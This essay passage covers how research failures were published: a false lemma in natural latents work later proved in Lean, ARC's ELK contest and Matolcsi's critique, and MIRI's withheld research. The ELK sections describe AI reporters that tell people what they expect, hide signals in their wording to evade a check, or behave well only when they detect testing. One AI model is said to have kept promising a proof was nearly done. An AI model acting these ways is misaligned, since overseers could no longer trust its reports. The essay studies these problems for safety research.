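Under Gillen's comment, the lemma's authors posted updates on their attempts to recover from the flaw. At their most pessimistic, they were more than 80% sure that it was fatal for a large part of their theory. They proposed a replacement lemma, found numerically that its most general form was false, and then proved a narrower form with the help of a language model. In the narrower form, resampling twice, once through each observation, gives a distribution that differs from the original by no more than the sum of the two original redundancy errors.

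The replacement holds where the first lemma failed because it uses the original weights throughout. KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the first of the two distributions it compares. The false lemma assumed that errors were small under the original weights and concluded that they were small under the new ones, which doesn't follow because an outcome can be very rare originally and much more common after resampling.

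On 31 October Lorell published a different repair, which changes the measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions U and V with their average, M = (U + V)/2:

JS(U‖V) = ½D(U‖M) + ½D(V‖M).

M is always at least half of U and half of V, so neither logarithm can exceed ln 2 and no term can grow without bound. The square root of this divergence is also a true distance, so the argument about hops works without any approximation. Lorell used this to prove that resampling leaves every error at no more than five times the sum of the original three. This established the lemma for the new measure but not for the one in the original conjecture, and Lorell wasn't sure whether it was right to switch everything to the new one.

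The earlier refutation had made readers more suspicious. One reader had an AI model write a program to search for counterexamples to the new lemma. The program found none, and the reader posted the entire transcript, including the code, which they admitted they hadn't read. A line reporting the result would have been useful, but the full transcript is a fair example of noise.

Gillen and Harwood meanwhile returned to the original conjecture. In an interim note, Harwood pointed out that two simple deterministic latents are always available. The first copies X or Y, and its only error is the uncertainty that remains about the copied observation when you know the other one. The second is a constant, and its only error is the mutual information I(X;Y).

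Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y is a report of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Copying costs 0.469 bits and ignoring costs 0.531, so copying is slightly better. If the report is wrong 20% of the time, copying costs 0.722 bits and ignoring only 0.278. For any two variables, then, there is a deterministic latent with an error of at most

min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)].

Harwood hoped to show that no stochastic latent could do much better than this minimum, which would have proved the conjecture. *Small Steps*, posted on 8 January 2026, describes two failed attempts by him and Gillen. In the first, they assumed that a latent had three small errors and looked for a contradiction, but found none. In the second, they treated a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. The standard inequality for mixtures gave an upper bound on the stochastic error, but they needed a lower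 bound. Inequalities in the other direction gave a ratio that could grow without limit.

A reader then showed, in a comment of a few sentences, that the inequality Gillen and Harwood were trying to prove is false. Let X and Y each be a string of 2k random bits, with the first k bits the same in both strings and the rest independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, yet I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are all k bits. The inequality would require a constant times zero to be at least k, which is impossible. If Gillen and Harwood had kept the stalled attempt private, they might have worked on it for months more.

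Harwood and Gillen had also almost proved the conjecture for two binary variables that each take either value half the time, with a worst-case ratio of about 1.82. Searches over variables with three values produced ratios of around 1.79, but they warned that these searches became much less reliable as the number of values grew. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the problem in a year or two.

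### The proof in Lean

Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell posted a proof in Lean after about a month of experiments with AI models. The proof shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most 1,771 times the total stochastic error of any other latent. Lorell declined to write the argument in prose because it was too ugly for human readers.

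The false proof had a constant of 9 and an argument that a person could follow. The constant in the correct proof was 1,771, and its own author hadn't studied the argument closely. But Lean checks every step, so nobody needed to spend 20 hours looking for a bad approximation in it.

Readers still had to check that the theorem in the file was the one Lorell meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that AI-generated Lean code is important evidence only after further tests. One reader provided an unusually good test. They had already written a formal statement of the same conjecture, without AI and before seeing Lorell's, and a small amount of extra code connected the new proof to it. They also ran the result through a checker that is harder to fool than Lean's ordinary one.

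Another contributor later extended the result, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to prove a bound for any number of observed variables. The contributor looked over the definitions and was happy with them. Lean correctly verified the proof, but the contributor then noticed that the theorem covered only latents recoverable from all the variables but one, when it was meant to cover latents recoverable from any single variable. The contributor has since proved the intended version as well.

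Readers rapidly lowered the constant to 698, then 517, then 96, and a single rewritten proof combining several people's work brought it below 7. Lorell's tests had suggested a true value of about 1.84, but other readers found distributions that needed 1.94, then 1.96, and finally more than 2. The best possible constant therefore lies between 2 and 7, although a factor of 2 is enough in a restricted binary case. Gillen and Harwood were right to be cautious about 1.82. A smaller constant is useful mainly because a proof that gets close to the true value is likely to explain why the theorem holds, which the proof of 1,771 doesn't do.

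### A stronger version that fails

The theorem adds the three errors together, so a deterministic latent can do worse on mediation and make up for it on redundancy. One reader wanted a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error must be no larger than the stochastic one's and its redundancy errors must still be within a constant factor.

Another reader posted a counterexample from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It uses the same noisy coin as before, where X is a fair flip and Y is a report of X that is wrong with probability q. The stochastic latent V equals X with probability λ and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is (1 − λ) × I(X;Y), because V accounts for the link between X and Y only when it isn't blank. One redundancy error is zero, because Y adds nothing about V once you know X. The other is the information X adds about V once you know Y, which is λ × h(q),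 where h(q) is the uncertainty about a coin that comes up heads with probability q.

The stronger version requires a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as V. A constant doesn't, because its mediation error is the full I(X;Y), which is slightly too much. Any latent that isn't constant has to separate some of the four possible outcomes of X and Y, and the cheapest way to do that has redundancy errors that total h(q). Copying X achieves this. The ratio between the deterministic and stochastic redundancy errors is therefore

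h(q) / (λ × h(q)) = 1/λ,

which has no upper limit.

With q = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, V has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits, and the best permitted deterministic latent has 0.469, a hundred times as much. This example doesn't contradict the original theorem, because V's errors add up to 0.530 bits and the constant latent's to 0.531. The strong version fails only because it rules out the constant latent for missing the mediation target by 0.005 bits. If the rule allowed any fixed amount of slack, the constant latent would qualify for small enough λ.

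The reader who had proposed the stronger version agreed that it was false and started work on a weaker one. Publication had almost no downside here, because anyone who knows the definitions can check the example by hand.

### The attempts that nobody had posted

After the success of August 2026, people reported several failures they hadn't mentioned before. One commenter had spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's model Fable to prove the theorem. Fable claimed a similar result with a large constant, but the commenter didn't trust it and asked for a version in Lean. The commenter gave up after a week in which the model found and patched dozens of flaws and kept saying it needed only a few more sessions. Another person had been running AI models on the problem to use up a weekly allowance, also without success. Similarly, in 2025 a reader had responded to the false proof by mentioning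 several simpler constructions they had tried without success.

Lorell probably didn't lose much by not knowing about these attempts. A proof that had dozens of patches and that its owner didn't believe would have taken other people a long time to check, and might well have been worthless. A sentence saying that Fable had failed would have been easy to write, but it would soon have been out of date because the models were improving quickly. The duplication also took little human time, which makes it less serious than duplicated work that people do themselves. One contributor to the later bounds spent a great many tokens but few hours, on a problem they didn't consider particularly important to the wider research.

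The independent formal statement of the conjecture looks like a better candidate for early publication. It was short, a person had written it, and anyone attempting a Lean proof would have needed a formal statement. But it was useful in August partly because Lorell hadn't used it. If he had copied it, his theorem would have contained any mistake in it, and comparing the two wouldn't have revealed that mistake.

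The false proof did more harm. Wentworth and Lorell expected almost all their later work on natural latents to depend on it, and planned to largely abandon the stochastic version. Within two weeks they had overhauled an older paper to match. The forum version of *Natural Latents*, posted on 4 September 2025, says that they could now use deterministic latents throughout without losing generality, and a later note adds that the proof had a fatal flaw. The paper's main theorems don't depend on the false result. But from October until the following August, nobody knew whether those theorems covered as many cases as Wentworth and Lorell had thought.

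Publication also changed other people's plans. Gillen and Harwood had meant to try for the bounty, but the announcement came just before they started, so they studied the proof instead. This was worth their time because the proof needed checking. In 20 hours, they found an error that the authors had missed despite having counterexamples.

Waiting longer to publish would probably not have helped. After four months on the problem, Wentworth and Lorell were already confident, and they had an innocent explanation for the evidence against their result. Only people with a different reason for running the calculations doubted that explanation. The false proof is still online, with a note at the top that one step is invalid and a link to the replacement proof.

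## Failed proposals and unsolved obstacles at the Alignment Research Center

Gillen and Harwood could refute the resampling lemma because it was a precise claim about numbers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley mostly works on problems that nobody can state so precisely yet. Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) says it has a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract.

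In 2021 and 2022, ARC invited people to propose solutions to one problem and published cases in which the proposals would fail. In 2025, David Matolcsi, a mathematician who had recently left ARC, published three posts on why he thought its whole plan was very unlikely to work. Most of the failed proposals can be explained in a paragraph each, but Matolcsi took more than a year to write his posts and still couldn't be sure whether he had found a failure or misunderstood the plan.

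### The diamond and the cameras

In the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the security cameras will show. People then choose a plan for which the predicted footage still shows the diamond.

But in some plans, a picture of the diamond covers the camera lens while a thief takes the real one. A good predictor probably contains the information that the diamond is gone, since that affects what happens next, but it outputs only camera images. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of extracting the information that a predictor contains but does not output.

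The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They want a direct translator, which answers based on what the predictor has computed. They may instead get a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the cameras would believe. The two agree whenever people can see what is going on, but differ when the cameras mislead people, which is when the answer matters.

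Christiano and his co-authors test ideas by playing both sides of a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training produces a human simulator. The breaker's story has to be coherent but doesn't have to be likely. If the builder can't rule it out, the proposal fails.

This standard makes failures easy to find and check, because a counterexample can be written in a paragraph without using a computer. It is also severe, because a strategy that fails in one odd case counts as broken even though it might still be useful on most real systems.

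### Two proposals and what broke them

Training the reporter on situations where people are sure of the answer is the obvious first proposal, but it doesn't rule out a human simulator, which would give all the same answers. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about a chatbot trained on a list of correct answers. The list fits "tell the truth" and "tell people what they believe" equally well, so there is no reason to expect the chatbot to learn one rather than the other. If the list contains mistakes that people believe, it favours the simulator.

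The builder can respond by penalizing complex reporters. A human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions from images, whereas a translator might only have to look up the part of the predictor that represents the diamond. If the simulator takes ten million parameters and the translator one million, training that penalizes larger reporters will produce the translator.

The breaker replies with a predictor that represents the world as atoms, or in concepts that people don't have. No single part of the predictor stands for the diamond, so the translator has to recognize a diamond in any arrangement of atoms, which might take a hundred million parameters. The simulator's size depends mainly on how people think, so it still takes ten million, and the penalty now selects it even though it is the wrong reporter.

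A later proposal, which won a prize, tried to make the human simulator bad at something the developers can measure. It forced the predictor to rely on the reporter's output. A human simulator passes on only what people believe and throws away other useful information, so the predictions should get worse, while a direct translator loses less.

A reporter can defeat this by hiding information in its wording. It might answer "the diamond is safe" when the diamond is there and "the diamond is still safe" when a thief has replaced it with a fake. Both answers mean the same thing to people, but the predictor can use the difference in wording to keep predicting well.

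### The 2022 prize

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. It had already published one or two counterexamples to each of several outsiders' ideas. The rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals* allowed ARC to describe an idea that several people had submitted and a counterexample to it. New entries then had to address that counterexample to be eligible, which gave entrants an unusually direct reason to read about other people's failures.

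In the first round of its ELK contest, ARC evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and gave $70,000 to eight of them. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC promised to release summaries of the proposals and their counterexamples after the deadline. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. The average full prize was about $7,800, nobody received the maximum, and about 141 proposals won nothing.

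ARC's *ELK prize results* groups the entries by strategy and gives counterexamples for each group, so readers don't have to work through 197 documents. The proposals in one group all failed in a known way, against a human simulator that picks its answers at random from what a person might believe and uses the predictor's internal state as its source of randomness.

Suppose the image is so blurred that a person would think a diamond and a glass copy equally likely. The simulator confidently answers "diamond" or "copy" depending on some irrelevant digit in the predictor's state. Its answers vary with that state just as a translator's would, so checking for this can't tell them apart. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so it gave the best proposals in the group only honorable mentions. The totals don't show how many of the unsuccessful entries also repeated known failures.

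Some entrants had trouble recognizing that known counterexamples already covered their ideas. In the forum comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted two rough ideas, one of which was to force the AI's concepts to stay compatible with people's. ARC had privately judged that existing counterexamples broadly covered both, and the entrant asked ARC to clarify why they didn't qualify. A public list of failures is less useful to newcomers who can't see that their idea is a version of something on it.

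Readers can also draw too broad a conclusion from a counterexample. Another unsuccessful entrant had proposed training many reporters, giving them all strange inputs, and looking for the outliers, because they expected translators to be rarer than simulators. Someone replied that a simulator can be slightly wrong in exponentially many ways, each more likely than the translator, so being unusual is little evidence that a reporter is a translator. The entrant agreed and called the idea "an interesting dead end", but also concluded, though nobody had shown it, that a huge class of other approaches had failed too, including every loss function used without some built-in preference among reporters.

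There is also some evidence that entrants built on each other's work. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, a prizewinner estimated that he would have been half as likely to think of his idea without an earlier public comment by Scott Viteri. He asked ARC to give Viteri 25% of the money. This is Viteri's Shapley value, the average of what he adds if he comes second (half the value) and if he comes first (nothing).

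The contest also gave people a way to enter the field. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* recommended it to newcomers because it required little background and asked for only one move and counter-move. People held weekend retreats on ELK, and many junior researchers used it to test their fit for theoretical work. This may have been as useful to ARC as the proposals, none of which solved the problem.

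### From honest answers to explanations

ARC's next approach was to ask why the diamond appears on camera. The plan in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, written in late 2022, starts with cases where nobody has tampered with anything. Researchers find the normal reason for the image, perhaps that light is bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. In a new case, they check whether the same reason applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the reason for the image changes even though the image looks the same.

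This plan needs a definition of "explanation". A proof would be ideal, but nobody expects to prove much about a network with billions of parameters, so ARC looked for heuristic explanations instead. These estimate a result from how the parts of a calculation fit together, and may assume two quantities are independent until somebody points out a connection.

Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13. A number near n has about a 1/ln n chance of being prime, which is about 1 in 13.8 near one million. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in 13.8² ≈ 191 tries. The sum of these chances over all n grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many pairs. The two numbers aren't in fact independent, because n + 2 is odd whenever n is, and there are similar links through 3, 5 and the other primes. Correcting for these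 links changes the estimate to about once in 145 but doesn't change the conclusion.

ARC's agenda depends on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. In ARC's version, every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation that, in the right formal language, isn't much longer than a statement of the fact. A neural network's behaviour is a mathematical fact, so a computer could search for its explanation while training the network, without any person having to understand what it finds.

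ARC had some success on a small scale. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains a tiny network trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Its estimate of the network's accuracy was much closer to the truth than the lower bounds other researchers had proved.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a plan with three hard parts: defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular case happened because of one. ARC expected significant progress on defining and checking within six months, and considered finding explanations the main technical risk. Publishing such a forecast is useful because people can compare it with what happened. More than two years later, Matolcsi reported that ARC had made the general formal language a lower priority and was focusing on the parts most relevant to neural networks.

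### "Obama" after "Barack"

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. His greatest worry was what he calls empirical regularities. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation of why those words go together would include the 2008 election and everything that led to it. None of that is inside the network, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to accept the pairing as an unexplained fact about its training data.

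But once some facts need no explanation, someone has to decide which ones. Suppose a model behaves well in every test. If researchers call that a regularity in the data and explain it no further, they will have the same explanation for an honest model as for the kind ARC wants to catch, which behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

ARC avoided the difficulty for a while by studying networks that do purely mathematical tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The inputs in these tasks follow a known rule, so in principle everything has an explanation. Matolcsi thought this was a reasonable warm-up but feared it left out the question that worried him most.

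The same problem arises when a model uses a search engine or asks people for help. Its success then depends on facts about the internet or human nature that nobody can extract in full from its weights. ARC answered that the explanation only had to contain as much knowledge as the model. Matolcsi couldn't see how this would explain the model's actual success, as opposed to its beliefs about its success.

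### The explanation budget

ARC wanted to score explanations with a formula, called a loss function, rather than draw a sharp line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. It would search for explanations using a fixed amount of compute, set as a percentage of the compute used to train the model. The search would start with whatever was easiest and most important to explain, and was meant to cover everything that could hide deception by the time the compute ran out.

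Matolcsi objected that nobody knew how to write such a formula. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts without connecting them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search rewarded for finding better explanations may use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned, and never reach the part about deception. Such discoveries could take arbitrarily more compute than training the model.

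The formula would therefore have to reward explaining only what the model understands. Matolcsi doubted that this made sense. It is hard to say what, if anything, a network that finds the second-largest number understands.

One possible way around this problem was to assume a catastrophe detector, a trusted system that can recognize any disastrous action but is too slow to run every time. ARC could then ask only why the detector so rarely raises an alarm, and trace the answer back to the relevant parts of the model. Most of ARC's theoretical work in Matolcsi's last six months there relied on this assumption. But he knew of no concrete plan for the tracing, and he didn't think the assumption had brought ARC much closer to a solution.

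Matolcsi had similar doubts about the check for abnormal reasons. If a robber arrives with a new kind of drill and the AI stops him in a new way, the diamond is safe for a slightly unusual reason, and the check might raise a false alarm. His colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. Matolcsi wasn't sure this was a real disagreement, because they had no algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

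ARC's proposed remedy relied on the traces that incomplete tampering leaves. If an AI fakes the picture on two cameras and you remove half of its actions, one camera shows a diamond and the other an empty case. An AI that is honestly protecting the diamond shouldn't produce this mismatch. But suppose the robber is trying to fake both pictures and the AI is defending both cameras. Removing half of the AI's actions then leaves one camera undefended and produces the same mismatch, so an honest AI appears to be tampering. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. The counterexample could have come from the ELK game, and a reader can check it in a minute without accepting the posts' other claims.

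Most of Matolcsi's other objections are that something is extremely ambitious and that nobody knows what it would look like. He admits that he seldom shows anything to be impossible. He compares the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another plans the road in New York. He gave the full plan about a 0% chance of success, and reports that people at ARC usually said 10–20%.

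### Why the account came late

Soon after joining ARC, Matolcsi noticed that many of its central questions weren't written down anywhere, which left job applicants poorly informed. He volunteered to write about the plans and the obstacles. ARC supported this, and secrecy had little to do with the delay that followed. He could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who understood it best, so he kept waiting until he understood them better.

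He never reached that point. After leaving, he decided that waiting longer would only make things worse, because his memory was fading and the agenda was changing without him. He also apologized for offering to write about the plans and then not doing it, which he thought was a large part of why ARC had published so little about them. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* then recommended the posts to its readers.

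Matolcsi later wrote in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that he had been very sceptical from the beginning, although he had earlier written that he was very sceptical by the time he left. After about six months, his arguments with Christiano and Xu were going in circles. After eight months, two visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. He stayed for another seven months, mainly because he was afraid he would find nothing else to do, and he felt intense shame while writing the posts.

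This makes the delay easier to understand. Matolcsi had to explain why he had spent 15 months on a plan he didn't believe in, without knowing whether the plan was flawed or he had misunderstood it. That is harder than publishing a counterexample, which only requires a researcher to admit that one idea was wrong.

An outside reader had already noticed part of the problem in a comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an earlier overview of the agenda. The reader liked heuristic arguments as a research direction but found only vague support for making the whole plan depend on them. Matolcsi could add what people inside ARC had tried and how they usually answered the objections.

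### The replies of 2025

Matolcsi thanked Xu for a reply to the posts and apologized for still not understanding it. It seems to be the reply that compares explaining a network with training one. As training lowers the loss, a network somehow learns to memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack" but to derive falling apples and falling pears from a common rule, though nobody tells it to. A good loss function for explanations might lead to the same choices, so that an explanation treats as basic only what the network treats as basic. A model's deliberate deception isn't basic in this sense, because the model has reasons for it.

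Matolcsi accepted that training divides a network's capacity well enough to produce a useful model of the world. But explaining the network is harder, because the explanation has to cover any scheming, even when the scheming doesn't improve the model's performance and including it doesn't simplify the explanation. It also has to leave out countless other details that don't affect performance. He didn't see what kind of loss function could do this.

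Another ARC researcher defended a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, arguing that it would probably be useful for something even if the grand plan failed. Matolcsi asked for an application that didn't depend on empirical regularities. After thinking it over and talking to others, the researcher conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid them, and that ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent. So publication changed at least one view inside ARC, on a point Matolcsi had presumably been raising there for a year.

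Matolcsi thought either the research was fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood the basics. A former colleague replied that Matolcsi might be misunderstanding only the finer details, since the discussions had gone several layers deep. Matolcsi answered that outsiders usually reached the unanswered questions within minutes. When he told friends that ARC wanted to estimate tiny probabilities only as well as the model knows them, they asked what that meant, and he couldn't explain it.

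The same thread has an example of how readers can misjudge a published failure. One commenter asked about ARC's paper on estimating the probability of rare outputs, which they thought showed that the approach was getting results. Matolcsi replied that the main result was negative, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. He added that these were only first experiments and were not conclusive.

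### The reply of 2026

In 2026, somebody who was "back at ARC" posted a much longer reply. This was almost certainly Christiano, who explained his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC*. He writes that ARC now has much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions, and that these answers are bolder and easier to prove wrong. He also confirms that ARC had no clear view on some of the questions in 2025.

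At that time, ARC expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano agrees that this was worrying, because "the model tells the truth" might then count as another such fact. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation. The rules of chess, the model's weights and a particular opponent determine how often the model wins. An explanation should therefore be able to predict, for example, that losing its queen makes the model 96.2% less likely to win, and this prediction should be more accurate than an estimate from playing a batch of games.

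Brute facts are now allowed only where data come from an unknown source, as with "Obama" following "Barack". Christiano would decide which brute facts to allow by preferring simple ones. The Obama pairing takes up a tiny part of a network. "This model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts about the data wouldn't select it.

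The budget problem changes because the mathematical object has changed. ARC used to imagine an estimator G(X | π), which estimates a quantity X with the help of an argument π. It now imagines a family of estimators

G_m(X | π),

where m is the amount of computation available. If X comes from a network with random weights, π can be empty and the estimate should still be good. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, π would be one explanation of roughly the same size, learned during training, that helps with typical questions about the network. A very specific question, one that takes n bits to single out, may need n more bits of advice.

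Under the old plan, the explanation had limited space for an endless number of unimportant details. Under the new one, G_m handles those details by computing for longer, and π only has to describe the structure that training put into the network, so nobody has to rank the details by importance. Christiano says that deciding which facts about the outside world to model is still a question of allocation, and he hopes to learn roughly the same facts as the AI did.

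### How this compares with ARC's other publications

Most of the change came from a decision in 2025 to pursue a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes this goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. It also introduces the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that for any type of network and any level of precision, some method that analyses the network's workings does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type.

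In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer, a physicist at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a number problem to illustrate the difference between sampling and ARC's kind of estimator. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 numbers are checked and 520 are even cases and 480 odd, sampling gives 40/1,000 = 0.04, because it assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC's kind of estimator starts at zero, since there is no reason to expect either outcome more often, and uses the checked scores only for those 1,000 numbers, not to predict the rest. It gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This estimate is much better, because the true average is very close to zero.

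Refusing to extrapolate matters for safety because a model may behave well on every input people test and badly on one they don't. ARC now has a method that estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than sampling. But the result is an average over random weights, and trained networks are far from random.

For trained networks, Winer confirms the outline of Christiano's reply. ARC wants to detect structure as training creates it and pass that structure to the estimator as advice. But Winer describes this part of the agenda as full of half-baked thoughts, and says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. He says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". So "we explain everything" is a goal that ARC has barely begun to test.

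Winer is also more cautious about real-world data. He argues that people can safely learn facts about the world from samples because nothing has shaped nature to mislead them, whereas training may have shaped a network to look good. He considers the remaining problems bounded and technical, but ARC has spent very little time on them. Winer can't even begin to say how to check whether the diamond is on camera for the normal reason, and nobody has turned the hope of doing so into a well-defined conjecture. In late 2022 ARC expected significant progress on this within six months, but it has mostly set the work aside for now.

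In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. That is at the bottom of the range Matolcsi reported from his time there, so the clearer plan hasn't made ARC's leader more optimistic than his colleagues used to be.

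Matolcsi's criticisms had some merit. A colleague conceded one of his main points in the comments, and ARC has since dropped the particular ideas about brute facts and budgets that he criticized. Those ideas are a dead end in the sense that the people who had them stopped pursuing them, but the wider programme is not a dead end, at least not yet. Christiano admits that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. Those steps include identifying the structure in trained networks, where Winer says that many of ARC's ideas are still half-baked. Matolcsi's objection to the budget may therefore still apply in a different form, as doubt about whether anyone can find π at all. Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

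Winer attributes the change of plan to technical progress, and there is no sign that the posts caused it. But the posts let readers see that the plan has changed, and Winer and Christiano both had to say which parts of the posts were out of date. Matolcsi didn't judge whether the new answers work. He thanked Christiano for the update and said he was no longer up to date enough to engage with it.

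## Research withheld and then abandoned: MIRI from 2018 to 2024

Matolcsi's account of ARC came late because he found it hard to write. By contrast, MIRI, the Berkeley group behind the 2015 corrigibility paper, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private, including those from its main project. Two years later it announced that this project had largely failed. It has said very little publicly about why.

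Until 2018, MIRI had mostly worked in the open. Its first research agenda, from 2014, set out problems in agent foundations. Its researchers published on how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements (logical induction), on decision theory, and on how an agent can reason about itself. In 2017 the institute added a second line of work, based on ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its executive director.

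Modern AI systems mostly learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce a measured error. The resulting system may work well even if nobody understands how. In its new project, MIRI looked for a different foundation, just as widely applicable, that people could understand and aim from the start. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares says the team was building software to test its theoretical intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. He gives no technical details.

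### Soares's reasons

MIRI called its policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Failures are unlikely to pass that test because, while a finished theorem may have an obvious user, a report of a dead end helps an unknown person who might otherwise have tried the same thing.

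MIRI adopted the policy partly because publishing might speed up dangerous AI, a risk Soares explained by comparing two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of something between 2 and 3 comes out between 1.41 and 1.74. It protects people from rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory isn't enough by itself to recognize a picture of a cat, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI should spread its ideas as widely as possible if they resembled interval arithmetic, but spreading them might do harm if they resembled probability theory. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which they resembled, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a long time.

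Soares also wanted researchers to think freely. Many of them, himself included, flinched from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet worked through. They reported thinking more widely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues and check it for danger only before making it public. Soares's evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own reports, and he describes no comparison of what open and closed retreats produced.

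A smaller reason for withholding research was to help researchers focus. Imagining how work will look to outsiders takes up attention, and Soares noted that many startup founders find it useful to work in secret. MIRI was also in a hurry, and explaining ideas left less time to come up with new ones.

Finally, Soares doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's current work to the journals of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations, and most scientists could safely skip the journals and wait for Maxwell. But by Soares's own account, Maxwell derived those equations by reading Faraday. And a project that fails never produces such equations, so outsiders who have to wait for them never learn what happened.

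Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money, get outside criticism and work with the few other people who cared about the same problems. He also conceded that the longer MIRI held a result back, the more likely somebody else was to waste time rediscovering it. He still expected the policy to speed up research overall.

### Reactions in 2018

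*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, an Axios article, described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios the step seemed useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

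Forum readers disagreed about the policy, and some had mixed views themselves. Under Rob Bensinger's link post *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Ben Pace called the policy sensible for a group that cared only about making research progress, but very bad for building a field. David Manheim recognized the problem of inhibited thinking from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give somebody the idea. He agreed that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss is a real drawback.

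Others worried about researchers outside MIRI. A commenter called TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on corrigibility and related topics, and said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had. Donald Hobson pointed out that many future researchers were still students, who learn the field and test their own ability by reading existing work. He suggested that MIRI post even rough scraps once it was confident they were safe, because dedicated readers would work through them.

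Charlie Steiner tried to guess what an alternative to gradient descent might look like. He doubted that any choice of model could avoid complexity, since a program that recognizes cats has to be complicated somehow, but he wondered whether such a program could be built from reusable pieces small enough for a person to understand. This may have been close to what MIRI was attempting, and his doubt may have been close to the reason it failed, but nobody outside MIRI can check either possibility.

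### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI was still reporting steady progress, though with disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was inherently too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

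Anyone considering a similar project would want to know whether MIRI executed a good idea badly or the theory itself was flawed. A better team should try again if the problem was execution, but if it was the theory, someone would have to repair it first.

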